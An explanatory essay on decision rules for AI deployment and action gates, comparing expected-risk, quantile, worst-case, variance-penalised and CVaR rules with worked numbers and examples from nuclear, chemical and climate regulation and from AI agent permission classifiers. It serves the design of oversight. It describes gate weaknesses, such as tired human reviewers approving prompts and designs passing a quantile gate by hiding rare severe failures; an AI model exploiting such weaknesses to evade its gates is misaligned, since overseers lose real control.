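# Decision rules for AI deployment gates: expected risk, upper quantiles and worst cases

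## What a deployment gate decides and what it does not know

A deployment gate is a rule that takes a proposal involving an AI system, together with an estimate of the harm it could do, and returns go, stop or escalate. Proposals may range from opening a new model to the public to letting an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software) delete one file. The people who run the gate do not know how likely harm is. They have test results, expert guesses and experience with earlier systems, and this evidence is often consistent with several quite different probabilities of harm.

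So a gate needs a rule for deciding under uncertainty. The three main kinds of rule base the decision on the average harm, a high quantile of the harm, or the worst case among the possibilities one takes seriously. These rules can give opposite answers from the same evidence, and the one that sounds more cautious is not always the more cautious one.

### The parts of a gate

Every gate has a proposal, a risk estimate, a threshold for that estimate, and a default that applies if the gate rejects the proposal. A release gate applies once to a whole model, while an action gate applies at run time to each action an agent proposes.

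*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example of the first kind for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. They do this once with the AI model in attackers' hands and once without it, and the difference is the harm the model adds. They then scale the result by the form of release. Access through a public programming interface counts as 1, vetted or internal access as less, and freely downloadable weights possibly as more. Their threshold is a billion dollars a year, a figure borrowed from a California law that applies it to a single incident, and they acknowledge the mismatch. For a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026, staying under that limit would require cutting attackers' effective access to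 about 1.5% of what a public interface gives, which implies added harm of some 67 billion dollars a year at full public access. A gate using this threshold would block public release but might allow a very restricted one. Anterola and colleagues offer the calculation as a help in setting thresholds, not as a release rule on its own, and most of its inputs are their own provisional judgements.

*CASEL* (2026) describes the simplest design for an action gate, which runs the agent's action directly if its risk score is at or below a threshold. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar gate in use inside a programming agent. A classifier checks each command the agent proposes for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If it finds none, the command runs. If it blocks the command, the agent usually looks for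 a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user about each command.

What a gate does by default deserves more thought than it usually gets. For releases whose risk is still unacceptable, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three options: add safeguards and reassess, halt the deployment, or recall a model already on the market. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, stress that one failed critical check is enough to block a system, however well it does elsewhere, and that developers should change the set of options if none passes every check. When a gate decides on individual actions, there may be no time for these steps. The control scheme in *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control*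 (2026) commits an action, rejects it or hands it to a human. If the system cannot fetch more evidence before the deadline, it rejects the action by default, except for reversible, medium-risk actions whose risk figures stay under set limits.

### Chance variation and model uncertainty

A risk estimate combines two kinds of uncertainty. Chance variation, which engineers call aleatory uncertainty, is the randomness that would remain even if we knew the true probabilities. Model uncertainty, which they call epistemic uncertainty, is not knowing what the true probabilities are ("model" here means a probability model, not an AI model). If exactly one command in a thousand destroys data, nobody can tell whether the next one will, because of chance variation. Not knowing whether the rate is one in a thousand or one in five is model uncertainty. Kutej and Rass (2026) point out in *Methods for Uncertainty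 Representation in Risk Management* that more data can reduce model uncertainty but not chance variation.

The second kind of uncertainty is often large for AI systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, which gives an estimated success rate of 0.2, but Anterola and colleagues note that the exact interval around such a result runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.56. Their damage estimate is also uncertain. It is proportional to a figure for global cybercrime losses of $500 billion a year, whose 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The $67 billion estimate above would be $13 billion at the low end of that interval and $130 billion at the high end. Public release fails the billion-dollar test at either end. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured harm rate depends not only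 on the AI model but also on how the testers tried to provoke harm, how they scored the answers, what threat they had in mind and how they drew their sample.

Kutej and Rass distinguish a further condition, ignorance, in which the analyst cannot name the relevant outcomes or give a plausible range. No rule that works from a list of theories covers ignorance, because even a worst-case rule guards only against the theories on the list.

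Suppose a developer wants to estimate the harm probability of a certain agent action, meaning the chance that one such action causes a defined harmful event. The developer has three theories, under which this probability is 0.001, 0.01 or 0.2, and gives them weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. These numbers are invented. The action is very probably fine, but there is a small chance that something about it is badly wrong.

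### Two things called "the 95% quantile"

The 95% quantile of a quantity is the level it stays at or below with probability 95%. People in finance call it value at risk. At a deployment gate, "95% quantile" can mean two things.

One is a quantile of the loss, the amount of harm that actually happens. If a harmful event counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0, the loss across the three theories combined is 0 with probability 0.9962, so its 95% and 99% quantiles are both 0. A gate that used the 95% quantile would allow the action at any threshold until the overall probability of harm passed 5%.

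The other is a quantile of one's belief about the harm probability. The theory with the lowest harm probability, 0.001, has a weight of 0.90, below the required 0.95. Adding the weight on 0.01 brings the total to 0.99, so the 95% quantile of belief is 0.01.

The gap closes when the agent repeats the action many times. Over 1,000 independent repetitions, all governed by the same unknown theory, the 95% quantile of the number of harmful events is 10, which is again 0.01 per action. Repetition mostly averages out chance variation but leaves the uncertainty about the theory. For a single action with a rare harm, though, the quantile of the loss is nearly useless, so the quantile rule worth discussing is the one about belief.

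### Three rules and two beliefs

The expected-risk rule allows an action if the weighted average of the theories' harm probabilities is at or below the threshold. The quantile rule allows it if the 95% quantile of belief about the harm probability is at or below the threshold. The worst-case rule allows it only if the harm probability is at or below the threshold under every theory in the ambiguity set, which is the set of theories the decision maker treats as possible.

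On the three-theory belief the average is

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0038,

and more than half of it comes from the theory with a weight of 1%. The quantile is 0.01 and the worst case 0.2. With a threshold of 0.005, only the expected-risk rule returns go. Loosen the threshold to 0.02 and the quantile rule does too. The worst-case rule blocks the action both times. So far the rules line up as one would expect, from bold to timid.

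Now suppose the belief is split between two theories. The harm probability is 0.001 under the first, which has weight 0.96, and 0.2 under the second, which has weight 0.04. The average rises to 0.00896, but the quantile drops to 0.001 because the lower-risk theory now covers more than 95% of the belief.

| Belief | Threshold | Expected-risk rule | Quantile rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
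| Three-theory | 0.005 | go (0.0038) | stop (0.01) | stop (0.2) |
| Three-theory | 0.02 | go (0.0038) | go (0.01) | stop (0.2) |
| Two-theory | 0.005 | stop (0.00896) | go (0.001) | stop (0.2) |
| Two-theory | 0.02 | go (0.00896) | go (0.001) | stop (0.2) |

With a threshold of 0.005, the quantile rule allows an action that the expected-risk rule stops, even though the chance of serious trouble has quadrupled. A 95% quantile does not reflect any bad theory that holds less than 5% of the belief. If the bad theory predicted certain disaster, with a risk of 1 instead of 0.2, the quantile would stay at 0.001 while the average would rise to about 0.041. If the risk stayed at 0.2 but the bad theory held two more percentage points of belief, the quantile would rise from 0.001 to 0.2, and the average from about 0.009 to 0.013. A quantile rule is therefore not always more cautious than an average,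 because the result depends on whether the bad theories hold enough belief to affect the quantile.

Nuclear engineers have faced this problem. An earthquake study for a reactor site combines many theories of the local geology, and each theory yields its own curve of how often shaking of a given strength will occur. As Mäntyniemi, Malm and colleagues explain in *Valorization of probabilistic seismic hazard results in Finland* (2023), the regulator then chooses how rare an earthquake the plant must withstand and which summary of the curves to use for its strength. In their survey, Belgium and Switzerland use the mean, Finland uses the median, and Germany uses the 84% quantile at northern sites and the median at southern ones. For very rare earthquakes, the mean can exceed even high quantiles.

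In 2005, the seismologists Abrahamson and Bommer argued against using the mean in such cases. They held that the weights on the theories express confidence and are not really probabilities, and that the mean is unstable. McGuire and colleagues replied that analysts should remove implausible theories or give them low weights, and that it is inappropriate to include them and then pick a summary that is insensitive to them. The reply looks right for the two-theory belief, because a developer who really gives 4% weight to a harm probability of one in five should not use a rule that ignores that 4%.

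Instability is still a concern. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, recall two American studies of the same nuclear sites around 1990. The studies had broadly similar medians, but one had much higher means because its team had allowed for a wider spread of theories. In the small example, few developers could defend giving the bad theory a weight of 4% rather than 1%, yet at 1% the average is 0.003 and the expected-risk rule returns go at a threshold of 0.005.

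The quantile and worst-case rules have a different weakness, because their results depend on what the analyst treats as chance and what as model uncertainty. A second analyst might look at the same action and see no rival theories. This analyst thinks that 90% of such commands have a harm probability of 0.001, 9% have 0.01 and 1% have 0.2, and that nobody can tell them apart in advance. The average is still 0.0038, but with only one theory the quantile and the worst case are 0.0038 too, so all three rules return go at a threshold of 0.005. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review of earthquake-hazard methods, makes this point about real hazard models, where switching between equally legitimate models can shift every quantile curve while leaving the mean about the same.

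For a single action, it doesn't matter whether uncertainty is classed as chance or as lack of knowledge. In the review's example, a rational person bets the same way on a coin before the toss, when the uncertainty is all chance, and after it, when the coin has landed but nobody has looked. The classification does matter over a thousand actions. The second analyst expects about four harmful events and can nearly rule out twenty, while the first faces a 1% chance of about two hundred. The review also allows an exception to deciding on the mean. If new knowledge may later push the mean over a legal limit and force an expensive refit, the decision should account for that possibility now.

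### A gate can err both ways

Stopping an action loses the value of completing it. Without that loss, the worst-case rule would be the obvious choice. The threshold already implies how to weigh that loss against harm, since 0.005 makes sense if a harmful event loses 200 times what a completed action is worth. On the three-theory belief, letting 10,000 such actions run gains 10,000 units and causes 38 harmful events on average, which lose 7,600 units. The rules that block these actions give up the remaining 2,400. On the two-theory belief, the quantile rule lets through about 90 harmful events on average, which lose about 17,900 units for the same gain of 10,000. These figures are averages, so they judge the other rules by the expected-risk rule's own standard. Someone who cares most about the 1% chance of 2,000 harmful events will not accept this comparison.

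A gate's record needs both the harm rate among the proposals it let through and the share of proposals it let through. *CASEL* calls these selective risk and coverage. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) gives the example of a model that may decline to answer. It answers 6,000 of 10,000 requests and gets 30 wrong, so its risk is 0.5% and its coverage is 60%. That satisfies an operator who tolerates 0.6% risk and needs 55% coverage, but not one who tolerates only 0.2% risk. If the model refused every request, it would make no errors but would be useless.

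According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), many agent systems never leave the experimental phase because risk assessors will not authorise behaviour they can neither characterise nor guarantee. Organisations usually respond by narrowing what the agent may do until it fits an ordinary risk assessment, which leaves mostly procedural tasks.

Escalating a decision to a person is less safe than it seems because people tire of reviewing prompts. Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off. It also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for the automatic classifier, and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session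 to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so the exact gap may not carry over to ordinary use. These limitations do less to explain the decline within a session. A gate that escalates too often can protect less than one that escalates rarely.

Holding back a whole model also deprives the people it would protect. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, cite Mozilla, which used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release. In their game-theoretic analysis of attackers and defenders, defenders fare better when the laboratory gives them the model before everyone else than under full release or a full embargo. The length of this early access should balance the benefit of their head start against the drawbacks of the delay.

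## Acting on expected risk, with or without a penalty for variance

A threshold of 0.005 weighs one harmful event against 200 completed actions, and the same reasoning gives a threshold for any gate. Let B be the benefit of going ahead, H the size of the harm if a harmful event happens, and p the harm probability. Going ahead is worth B − pH on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the expected-risk rule returns go when

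p ≤ B/H.

If stopping itself causes a loss C, such as a customer left waiting, the threshold rises to (B + C)/H. Setting a threshold therefore implies a dollar value for the harm, even if the operator doesn't realize it. If C is zero, an operator who stops tasks worth $10 whenever the harm probability exceeds one in a million is treating the harm as a loss of $10 million.

### Why the spread of theories drops out

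A developer who does not know p, but gives weight w₁ to the theory that it equals p₁, w₂ to the theory that it equals p₂ and so on, expects to lose

w₁p₁H + w₂p₂H + … = H × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …).

The decision depends only on the weighted average of the harm probabilities. Under the three-theory belief that average is 0.0038, so a developer who knew the rate was exactly 0.0038 would make the same decision.

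For a single action with one possible harm, only the overall probability of that harm matters, even to people who dislike risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence*, a 1986 article on American health regulation, compare two chemicals. A year's exposure to chemical A carries a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. The average risk from B is 0.05 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the risk from A, though many people would feel safer with A. With either chemical, an exposed person either gets cancer or does not, so risk aversion gives no reason to prefer the one with the higher overall probability of cancer.

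If losses are additive, the expected total loss from many actions is still the number of actions times the average harm probability times H. This is true even if the harms are strongly linked, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

### The case for averaging

The most general argument comes from decision theory. The 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, considers a person whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions. The person can compare any two gambles. The preferences are not circular. No outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. And if the person prefers gamble X to gamble Y, they also prefer a coin toss between X and a third gamble Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. Such a person chooses as if they gave each outcome a number, its utility, and picked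 the gamble with the highest average utility. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) extended the result to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities, which justifies averaging over theories by their weights.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth condition, independence, which the other two families of rules violate. The 95% quantile of the two-theory belief stays the same however dangerous the bad theory becomes, and the worst-case rule gives the same result if every theory except the worst one gets more dangerous.

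The axioms justify ranking options by average utility, though, and average loss is a special case. The two agree for one action with one kind of harm, since H can then stand for however bad the harm is. They can disagree when losses vary in size or accumulate. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) notes that many people prefer known odds to unknown ones, contrary to expected utility theory. It also notes that minimising an expected loss can be sensitive to errors in the distribution, including the bias from picking whichever option has the best estimate.

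A second argument for using plain averages, even when utility makes people averse to risk, is that a risk can be spread over many people. People will usually pay more than the expected loss to be rid of a risk. In an example from Nichols and Zeckhauser, a homeowner pays $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1-in-1,000 chance of fire, although the expected loss is only $100. For small risks, this extra payment, the risk premium, grows with the square of the amount at stake. If n people share a loss equally, each person's premium is therefore about n² times smaller, and the total is about n times smaller. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind concluded in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970) that a government spreading a project's gains and losses over millions of taxpayers can judge it by its average alone.

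Their argument requires a loss that people can divide among themselves and that is unrelated to their other income. Money paid from an insurance pool for deleted files fits well, but an epidemic does not, because each patient bears a whole illness and exposing more people causes more illness rather than dividing it into smaller shares.

Repetition helps in a similar way, by making the average a forecast of what the operator will actually get. If the harm probability is known to be 0.0038 and 10,000 actions are independent, the number of harmful events will be 38, give or take about 6. With B = 1 and H = 200, the operator loses only if there are more than 50 events, which happens less than 3% of the time.

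So the rule is at its best for an action gate that checks thousands of small, unrelated actions whose effects someone can repair.

### Linked harms and permanent decisions

Under the three-theory belief, the same 10,000 actions have the same average net gain, 2,400, but no plausible outcome is near that average, because one unknown theory governs all the actions. The operator gains about 8,000 with probability 90%, loses about 10,000 with probability 9%, and loses about 390,000 with probability 1%. Even over 1,000 actions, the number of harmful events has a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 20, though its average is 3.8. The standard deviation would be about 2 if the operator knew the rate to be 0.0038.

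This is an objection only if the two-hundredth harmful event does more damage than the first. Nichols and Zeckhauser consider that question by treating their two chemicals as rival pesticides. A million people will be exposed to whichever one the regulator allows. A would cause about 100 cancers a year. B would cause none with probability 95% and about 1,000 with probability 5%. (They print figures ten times lower, apparently by mistake, but the ratios are the same.) Some people think society should choose A to avoid the worst outcome. Nichols and Zeckhauser disagree, because every individual is safer with B. They are also very sceptical that a thousand deaths in one accident are worse than a thousand separate deaths. If the loss grew with the square of the number killed, as some writers had proposed, society should do no more to prevent a million separate deaths than to prevent one accident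 that kills a thousand people.

That seems right for scattered cancers, and they limit the claim largely to such cases. It is less convincing for harms that can exceed the capacity to repair them. A company can restore deleted files for four customers in an afternoon but may be unable to do so for two hundred at once. If damage grew with the square of the number of events, the expected damage from 1,000 actions would be about 23 times as high under the three-theory belief as at a known rate of 0.0038. Expected-utility theory can account for this by including that growth in the loss before averaging, which a gate that multiplies a fixed H by an average probability does not do.

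Irreversibility raises a different problem, because B/H compares releasing now with never releasing. Suppose a release would lead to 10,000 actions, again with B = 1 and H = 200, and that in the time the first 1,000 take, the developer can find out which of the three theories is true, either by testing the model or by watching it in use. If the developer can withdraw the model, it should release it immediately. The first 1,000 actions gain 240 on average. The other 9,000 go ahead only if the harm probability turns out to be 0.001. That case has a weight of 0.90 and yields 0.8 per action, so these actions add 6,480 on average, for a total of 6,720.

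If the developer cannot withdraw the model, as with published weights, releasing at once gains only 2,400 on average, while testing first and then deciding gains 6,480. The average harm probability is below B/H whether or not the model can be withdrawn, but the developer should release at once only if it can be. Comparing average gains gives the right answer only if the options include testing before deciding. H must also include the future value lost if a harm ends the operator's business or does something worse.

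### When the average is infinite

Some losses have no finite average. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x is 1/xᵏ, for every x above 1. With k = 3, the average loss is 1.5. With k = 1 or less, it is infinite, because the chance of a larger loss shrinks too slowly to offset its size. If only deployment has an infinite expected loss, a gate that minimizes expected loss would never open. If stopping leaves some of the same danger in place, both options have an infinite expected loss and the rule cannot rank them.

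Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, derived this from quite ordinary assumptions. Let Y be the logarithmic growth of consumption between now and the distant future, and let η measure how strongly people mind a fall in consumption. The value of giving future people one more unit of consumption for certain is then proportional to the average of e^(−ηY). If Y is normally distributed with known mean μ and standard deviation s, this average is exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite.

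Now suppose that economists have to estimate s from n observations. Averaging the bell curve over the plausible values of s gives a curve with much fatter tails, known as Student's t. Far out on the bad side, its height falls only as a power of the distance, while e^(−ηY) grows exponentially, so the average is infinite. It remains infinite for any finite amount of data, because a limited record contains the least information about rare disasters. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. It implies that the vaguer the small probabilities of disaster are, the less one can ignore them, which is the opposite of common practice.

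To get a finite answer, Weitzman capped the possible loss at something like the value of a statistical life (the amount people will pay to avoid small risks of death, scaled up to one death), but for civilisation as a whole. The conclusion then depends heavily on the cap, which nobody knows and which is presumably very large.

Nordhaus (2010) replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the theorem needs both very fat tails and a utility that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. People with such a utility would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit, even one in 10 to the power of a million, and no society behaves like that. He added that the theorem does not include policies. An asteroid too big for any programme to deflect might dominate the expected loss and still have no bearing on which programme to choose.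 A gate needs the difference in expected loss between going ahead and stopping. Anterola and colleagues take this approach when they estimate the harm an AI model adds to cyberattacks.

Nordhaus also estimated how fat the tail is, using economic records of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He fitted a power law to the largest falls in output over ten-year periods and found an exponent of about 4.2. In a simplified version of the theorem, even an exponent of 3 would lead to an infinite average only if η were at least 4, which he considers higher than people normally show. This evidence is weaker than the other replies because the exponent for falls of more than 70% was only 2.4, with a wide margin of error, and no country's record since 1950 includes the kind of event Weitzman was worried about.

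Weitzman (2011) replied in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, which emphasizes basic ideas over technicalities and uses examples to argue that rare, extreme outcomes inevitably influence the analysis. Nordhaus had already largely accepted this. He distinguishes weak tail dominance, where extreme events matter a great deal but the result converges as one includes rarer ones, from strong tail dominance, where the result never converges.

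A gate can test for this by capping the loss and then raising the cap. In the power-law example with k = 3, the average loss is practically the same whether the cap is a million or a billion. With k = 1, raising the cap from a million to a billion raises the average from 14.8 to 21.7, an increase of less than half. With k = 0.5, the average rises from about 2,000 to about 63,000. If a release passes at every cap anyone will defend, the infinite average has no practical importance. If it passes at one defensible cap but fails at another, the expected-risk rule alone can't decide the case, and the people in charge should know that the result depends on the choice of cap.

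### Means against upper bounds

American regulators have long disagreed about whether to act on the mean. The staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1999) explained that the commission's safety goals handle uncertainty implicitly, because they apply to the mean of the probability distribution. In its 1986 guidelines for chemicals that cause cancer, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) instead asked for a "plausible upper bound" on the risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued against that practice in *The Perils of Prudence*.

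Their main complaint was that cautious assumptions multiply one another's effects. An EPA assessment might assume that a plant ran at full capacity, that someone spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot, that people respond like the most sensitive strain of animal tested, and that benign tumours count as cancers. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor doubles each one's expected value, the result is 32 times the expected risk. For a dry-cleaning solvent, other analysts found that using two plausible values for each of three factors gave estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000.

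Upper bounds exaggerate some risks more than others, so they can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who bans B may push people towards the worse chemical. The less anyone knows about a risk, the more an upper bound inflates it. An AI developer that uses upper bounds for biological misuse, where data are scarce, and measured rates for fraud could misdirect its safeguards in the same way.

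Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to attach probabilities to the competing estimates and officials to act on the mean. If a cancer risk is 1 in 100,000 with probability 90% and 1 in 10,000 with probability 10%, the mean is 1.9 in 100,000, about a fifth of the upper figure and nearly twice the most likely one. They admitted that for some steps, such as extrapolating from animals to humans, the probabilities would have to come from experts' subjective judgement.

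Finkel replied in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative* (1989) that estimates that look exaggerated may not be. Assessments also leave things out, such as the fumes people inhale from hot tap water and the far greater variation among people than among laboratory rats. When the EPA lowered its figure for the solvent methylene chloride ninefold, an analysis by government scientists implied that a true 95% upper estimate would have been 1.5 times higher than the old figure.

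The mathematical part of the reply matters most for gates. Finkel (1994), in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, considers a risk whose median estimate is X and which could easily be ten times higher or lower. With a typical skewed distribution, the mean is 14X and the 90% quantile is 19X. If the uncertainty is a factor of 25 either way, the mean is about equal to the 95% quantile, and beyond a factor of about 27 it is higher. When uncertainty is that wide, multiplying several 95% estimates gives a result below the true mean. The complaint about compounding therefore holds only if each cautious value exceeds its expected value, as in the example with five doubled factors. Finkel adds that calculating such a mean requires first working out how bad the upper end is.

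His other argument is that people do not regard the two kinds of error as equal. A traveller would rather reach the airport ten minutes early than ten minutes late, and so allows more than the average travel time. That is true, but it is consistent with minimising expected loss. If a minute's lateness is 19 times as bad as a minute's waiting, the departure time that minimises expected loss allows for the 95% quantile of travel time, because 19/(19 + 1) = 0.95. For a gate that can only go or stop, the same calculation gives the threshold B/H. H already includes the greater severity of harm, so raising the probability as well would count it twice.

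The committee that published Finkel's essay also published a rejoinder, the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. It accepts that in theory the mean may be the best single number for a decision, but argues for giving officials the whole distribution. For example, officials should be told if a substance is either harmless or quite dangerous depending on which of two theories is true. The rejoinder also describes how the upper bound on the cancer risk from formaldehyde fell from 0.016 to 0.0028 and then to 0.00033 as researchers learned how much of it reaches the tissues, while the lower limit stayed at zero.

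That history suggests that requiring developers to pass an upper bound gives them a reason to pay for tests, a practical advantage that neither side stressed. What they learn from testing tends to lower the bound. Under a gate based on the mean, a developer whose mean is already below the threshold has no such reason, because another test could only leave the decision at "go" or change it to "stop". If the developer does not bear the harm itself, a gate based on the mean probably needs a separate testing requirement.

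Nichols and Zeckhauser have the better case on the main question, provided that the mean includes the full upper tail. Caution belongs in the value placed on harm, where people can see it and argue about it. Institutions may still add more caution than they admit. The US Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines is a release gate, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, find that the agency gives too much weight to harm from drugs it approves compared with harm from withholding good ones, partly because it wants to avoid blame.

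### Adding a penalty for variance

An operator who wants to treat the 1% chance of 2,000 harmful events as worse than its average can keep a single score and add a penalty for spread. The usual derivation starts from a person who weighs a loss L by e^(aL), so that each further unit of loss hurts more than the one before. The constant a measures risk aversion. The risk-adjusted value V is the certain loss that this person finds exactly as bad as the gamble. It satisfies e^(aV) = E[e^(aL)], where E stands for the average, so

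V = (1/a) × ln E[e^(aL)].

If aL is small, e^(aL) is close to 1 + aL + a²L²/2. Taking the average and then the logarithm, and dropping terms smaller than a², leaves

V ≈ mean of L + (a/2) × variance of L,

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. The formula is exact if L follows a bell curve. Otherwise the next term depends on how lopsided the losses are.

The penalty can separate two cases with the same expected loss. Suppose 1,000 actions have a total benefit of 1,000, with H = 200 and a = 0.00004. The expected loss is 760 under both the three-theory belief and a known rate of 0.0038. With the known rate, the penalty is about 3, so the gate returns go. With the three-theory belief, the penalty is about 319, which brings the total to 1,079, so the gate returns stop. The exact formula gives 1,328, so the approximation is already somewhat low. For one action taken alone,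 the variance is the same in both cases, as it should be.

The same formula comes out of a seemingly different idea. Instead of disliking spread, suppose the decision maker distrusts the probabilities. An imaginary opponent may replace the estimated distribution P by another distribution Q to make the expected loss as high as possible, but pays a charge for moving away from P. The charge is D(Q, P)/δ, where δ sets how much distrust there is and D is a divergence, a measure of how far Q is from P. It is the average over P of φ(q/p), where q/p is the factor by which an outcome's probability changes and φ is a smooth bowl-shaped function that is zero, and flat, at 1. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, give the result for rewards. For losses it becomes

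worst case of (expected loss − D/δ) = mean + δ/(2φ″(1)) × variance + a remainder,

where φ″(1) is the curvature of the bowl at its lowest point, and the remainder shrinks faster than δ.

Each new probability can be written as q = p(1 + t). When t is small, the penalty for changing the probabilities is about φ″(1)/(2δ) times the average of t². Raising t for an outcome increases the expected loss in proportion to that outcome's loss. The opponent's best choice is therefore t = δ(L − mean)/φ″(1), which makes outcomes with above-average losses more likely and those with below-average losses less likely. Substituting this into the objective gives the variance term.

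When δ is small, the penalised worst case is thus nearly the same as a mean with a variance penalty. If D is relative entropy, the most common choice, the worst case equals (1/δ) × ln E[e^(δL)] for any δ, which is exactly V with a = δ. A risk-averse operator who trusts the probabilities can therefore end up with the same gate as one who cares only about the average but distrusts the probabilities. Gotoh and colleagues restrict their theory to small δ and use it to choose how much distrust to build in.

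### Where the variance penalty fails

Deployment gates mostly deal with harms that are rare and large, which is where the approximation is worst. Take a loss M with probability 0.001 and no loss otherwise, and let aM = 10. The exact risk-adjusted value is

(1/a) × ln(0.999 + 0.001 × e¹⁰) = 3.14/a.

In the approximation, the mean is 0.01/a and the penalty is 0.05/a, for a total of 0.06/a, which is too low by a factor of about 52. If M is 1,000, the exact value is 314 and the approximation is 6, so a gate using the approximation would accept this danger for a benefit of 10.

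The approximation fails because it assumes that the imaginary opponent raises the probability of the loss from 0.001 to only 0.011, while under relative entropy the opponent raises it to about 0.96. The smaller rise is the true worst case under a different penalty, based on the square of t. Two divergences that are interchangeable for small δ can therefore give results that differ fiftyfold here. When disasters are rare, choosing a divergence is a substantive decision about how far to distrust the estimates.

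The other failure is that the gate can reject an option that cannot do any harm. Suppose an option has no effect with probability 0.99 and gains 100 with probability 0.01, like an agent that usually finds nothing but occasionally discovers a serious security hole. The average gain is 1 and the variance is 99. If the gate subtracts 0.05 times the variance, the score is 1 − 4.95 = −3.95 and the gate rejects the option. The exact formula with the same risk aversion, a = 0.1, gives a value of about +0.10, so the gate would accept it.

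Variance counts unexpectedly good outcomes as risk, and leaving benefits out of the calculation only partly fixes this. Under the same score, a certain loss of 100 ranks better than a 99% chance of losing 100 and a 1% chance of losing nothing. The formula for t gives −9.9 for the outcome that loses nothing, which would mean a negative probability. The score is guaranteed not to penalize good luck only if a times the gap between the mean loss and the smallest possible loss is at most 1. To avoid the first failure as well, a times the largest loss should be well below 1.

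If a developer has a short list of theories and outcomes, the exact formula takes one line of code, so there is little reason to approximate it. However, Weitzman defines a fat tail as one for which averages like E[e^(aL)] are infinite. The exact value is therefore infinite for any fat-tailed loss, even if the mean and variance are finite, so someone still has to specify how large the loss could be.

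## Upper quantiles, chance constraints and the average of the worst cases

A quantile can be used without assuming a cap on the loss. If the chance of losing more than x is 1/xᵏ, the 95% quantile is 20^(1/k), which is 2.7 for k = 3, 20 for k = 1 and 400 for k = 0.5. The average loss is infinite in the last two cases. The quantile stays finite because it doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond it are, which is also the main objection to it.

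### Value at risk as a limit on loss

A value-at-risk gate returns go if the 95% quantile of the loss is at most b, the largest loss the operator is prepared to plan for. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) mentions 90% and 99% as other common levels.

Operations researchers know the same rule as a chance constraint, which Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced in 1959. If L is the loss, the constraint is

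P(L ≤ b) ≥ 0.95,

and it holds exactly when the 95% value at risk is at most b. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, describe such constraints as a compromise, since keeping within the limit in every possible case may be too expensive or impossible. The quantile rule for beliefs is a chance constraint too, with the unknown harm probability in place of the loss.

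The rule makes most sense when crossing the limit matters much more than how far it is crossed. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost 100 has good reason to ask how likely a loss of that size is. A loss of 1,000 would be no worse for its owners, though it may be ten times worse for its customers.

A developer can also pass a quantile gate by making failures rarer but much worse. Suppose one design of an agent has a 6% chance of losing 10, so its 95% value at risk is 10. Another has a 4% chance of losing 10,000. Its value at risk is 0, although its average loss is 400 instead of 0.6. This can happen without anyone intending it, because software that searches thousands of designs for the lowest value at risk will tend to find ones whose losses lie beyond the quantile.

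### Averaging the worst 5%

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, or whatever other fraction one chooses. It is 10 for the first design and 8,000 for the second. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that one can calculate it without first finding the quantile:

CVaR = the minimum over t of { t + E[(L − t)₊]/0.05 },

where (L − t)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds t, or zero if it does not.

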